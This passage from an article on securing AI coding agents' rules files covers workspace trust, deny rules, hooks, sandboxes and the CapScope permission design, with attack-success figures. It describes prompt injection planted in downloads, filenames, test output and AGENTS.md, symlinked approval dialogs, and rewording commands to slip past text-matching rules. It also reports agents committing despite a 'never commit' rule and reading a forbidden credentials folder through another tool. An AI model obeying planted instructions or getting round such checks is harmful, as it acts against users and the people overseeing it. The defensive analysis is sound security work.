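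An approval prompt also helps only if it shows what will happen. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites research on approval dialogs whose text the agent supplies, and security reports of dialogs that show one path while a symbolic link (a file that points to another) redirects the write elsewhere. And people approve things in a hurry, especially when most prompts are harmless.

### Trust prompts for new folders

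A trust prompt asks the user whether to trust a folder before the software lets its contents take full effect. VS Code has a Restricted Mode for unfamiliar projects, and Microsoft advises checking a project's tasks, hooks and tool servers before turning that mode off. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which would normally include Downloads. In read-only mode, an agent that obeyed the planted AGENTS.md would have needed approval to install the package.

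Workspace trust requires users to decide whether to trust a folder early, when they know least about the project. Their decision also covers files added later, such as new downloads in a trusted Downloads folder. Cursor turns workspace trust off by default. When it is on, users must trust a folder before they can use the agent there, because Cursor's AI features don't work in restricted mode. Cursor recommends opening untrusted projects in a basic text editor.

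Some companies nevertheless rely on the trust prompt as the main defence. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack that puts instructions in file names. The vendor declined to fix the flaw because it expected Workspace Trust to prevent the attack. That expectation is reasonable for a stranger's project, but Workspace Trust doesn't help when a project the user already trusts receives a malicious change. In two coding agents, trusting a project can also let configuration files run the project's code immediately, before the user's first request, according to *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*.

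### Blocking the action itself

Developers often write security prohibitions into the rules file. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security-related content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files, and examines which of these rules Claude Code could enforce through its settings instead.

Without such a setting, the rule is only a request, which the model may not follow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints that Claude Code committed changes despite a "never commit" rule in CLAUDE.md. The complaints show that this happens but not how often. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran four agents with and without a 278-word rules file. Three met boundaries such as a forbidden address or a destructive shortcut. They tried to cross one in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it. That is too few attempts to tell whether the file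 made a difference.

A permission rule or a hook works regardless of what the rules file contains. A deny rule in Claude Code blocks matching actions even when the user has switched off all approval prompts. A PreToolUse hook runs a team's own program before each action, and that program can block the action. OpenAI's Codex rules can allow commands that start with given text, forbid them or require approval for them. The equivalent setting in Copilot only forces an approval prompt, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, and the software may run a read-only or sandboxed command without checking the rule.

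Most of these rules match text, so they can miss a forbidden command that is written differently. For example, a rule against `git push` doesn't match the command when there is an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic recommends using a hook when a restriction has to be firm. One of the collected complaints describes an agent reading a forbidden credentials folder through another tool.

Sandboxes, which restrict what commands can reach, don't have this problem, but they usually leave the project writable. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises treating files that a sandboxed agent has changed like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

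Claude Code's auto mode checks what an action does, which covers more cases than matching its wording. By default, it blocks launching another agent without approvals or a sandbox. The attacker's file in the Downloads folder contained instructions for Codex to do this. Auto mode also blocks redirecting requests to an outside server that doesn't fit the task, which resembles the attack that worked on Claude Code about half the time.

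Claude Code doesn't send the second model the contents of web pages or source files, so an attacker can't use them to influence it directly. But it does send CLAUDE.md. If that file contains a rule such as "never force push", both models receive it. A planted CLAUDE.md also reaches both the agent and the second model that checks it, and Anthropic gives no figures on how often the second model still blocks the attack.

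### When a project's text carries no authority

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes a stricter design called CapScope, which treats everything in the project as untrusted, including AGENTS.md. The model may read and follow the text, but the text cannot give an agent permission to act.

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. CapScope first sends a model only the request and the names of the project's files. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need, and ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. A coordinating agent starts reading the project only after this limit is set. It gives each helper a smaller set of permissions. One helper can run the tests but not edit anything, and another can edit the source code.

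An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to put a new signing key in the source code. The helper that runs the tests reads the instruction and tries to make the edit. An ordinary list of forbidden actions wouldn't catch this, because editing source code is a normal part of the job. CapScope blocks the edit because this helper doesn't have write permission.

Formally, a permission is a pair $(e, \varphi)$, where $e$ is a kind of effect (read, write or execute) and $\varphi$ is a test of the details, such as whether a path is inside `src/`. If $\Sigma_i$ is the set of permissions that agent $i$ holds, a request to use tool $t$ with details $a$ goes ahead only if

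$$\exists\,(e,\varphi)\in\Sigma_i:\quad \text{effect}(t)=e \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(a)\text{ is true}.$$

The check does not depend on how the request is worded. The researchers tested the design on five small Python repairs, with planted text in five places and three trials of each combination.

| Restrictions | Attack carried out | Repair finished | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
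| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Permissions tailored to the task but shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list did almost nothing to stop the attacks, because they relied on ordinary-looking actions such as running one of the project's own scripts. Teams whose permission rules name only well-known dangerous commands such as `rm -rf` may be vulnerable to the same attacks.

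Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted request in 34 runs, so the improvement came from blocking the action, not from the model being more careful. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which was also the most effective place to plant text under the shared permissions (11 of 15). The coordinating agent loads that file automatically and also proposes the helpers' permissions, so planted text can influence which permissions the agent proposes within the upper limit.

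The restrictions more than doubled the average run time. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, the model kept repeating the blocked request. A user might end this sooner, but the experiment didn't include one. It tested only small repairs by one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, so the results may differ for larger tasks and better models.

CapScope's largest drawback may be that it blocks actions a legitimate rules file requires, and the experiment didn't measure this either. If AGENTS.md contains "Run `make generate` after changing the database", a model that has seen only file names may not predict that command, and CapScope will then block it. In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction left out even the permission to edit the source code. The developer could approve the missing action, but frequent requests would again lead people to approve without reading.

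CapScope also doesn't affect advice about how to write code. An agent with permission to edit a file can still follow an outdated line about `print` or a planted recommendation to leave out a safety check. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that coding agents generally focus on restricting actions rather than cleaning up the model's input. Bad advice therefore has to be caught by reading the rules or testing the code.

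### Finding wrong, outdated and unexplained rules

Since September, Claude Code has had a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that checks rules files. According to Anthropic, it looks for references to missing files or commands, instructions written for older models, and files that contradict each other. It proposes edits but applies none until the developer agrees. Anthropic hasn't published how many bad lines the command finds, and it might miss a rule such as the one about mocks, which doesn't refer to anything missing or contradict another rule.

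The agent's final message can reveal problems that an audit misses, because it comes from a session where the rule affected real work. Claude Code often names the rules file unprompted. Other agents may need a reminder like the sentence Xu and Wu added, which got Codex to list conflicts it otherwise seldom mentioned.

A planted instruction to keep quiet can suppress such a message. Claude Code's InstructionsLoaded hook is harder to suppress because the software itself records which files it loaded, when and why. The record can show an unexpected file, but not which line in it influenced the code.

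### A worked review of a 40-line file

Suppose a team has a CLAUDE.md with 40 lines of instructions, 15 of which the agent wrote. A developer who knows the project reviews it, starting with a scan for invisible characters and a prompt audit. The numbers are invented but realistic.

| Decision | Lines people wrote | Lines the agent wrote | Minutes per line | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as it is | 12 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
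| Annotate or narrow | 5 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Test | 3 | 2 | 12 | 60 |
| Delete | 4 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Replace with a permission rule | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | | 146 |

The developer keeps lines that are correct, have a clear purpose and contain something the agent couldn't work out from the code, such as "The staging database resets every night."

Maintainers can annotate a broad rule with its reason or narrow it. For example, a rule against external services in tests becomes "Don't call the live payment service in checkout tests, because it charges a real card. The practice service is fine." The reason has to be in the line itself because it shows the agent where the rule stops applying. The date and the incident behind the rule are only for the maintainers, so they can go in an HTML comment.

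Suppose nobody remembers why a rules file requires running the tests one at a time. A developer can check whether the line makes a difference by picking a task where it could matter and having the agent do the task three times with the line and three times without.

The line "Use print() for progress messages" is deleted because the team has switched to logging. A list of folders is also deleted because the agent can see them for itself. Six of the ten deletions are lines the agent wrote, mostly descriptions from its first draft of the file.

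The developer replaces "Never force push" with a deny rule and spends most of the 15 minutes checking that it also blocks other ways of writing the command.

The scan and the audit add about 15 minutes, and a colleague needs another 20 to review the result in a separate pull request. The whole job takes about three hours. If the team has only one hour, it could start with the 15 lines the agent wrote, which take 55 minutes, because the session that produced them is over and perhaps nobody ever decided how broadly they should apply. They aren't necessarily worse than the other lines.

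The five tests need 30 agent sessions, which should cost only a few dollars if they are as short as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays. Most of the hour goes into choosing the tasks and reading the results. Three sessions without a line are weak evidence that it is unnecessary, however. If the old problem would return in one session out of five, the chance of missing it in all three is

$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%.$$

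With ten sessions, the chance falls to about 11%. The developer can accept the result of three sessions for a line about test speed, but should run more before deleting a line that might prevent data loss.
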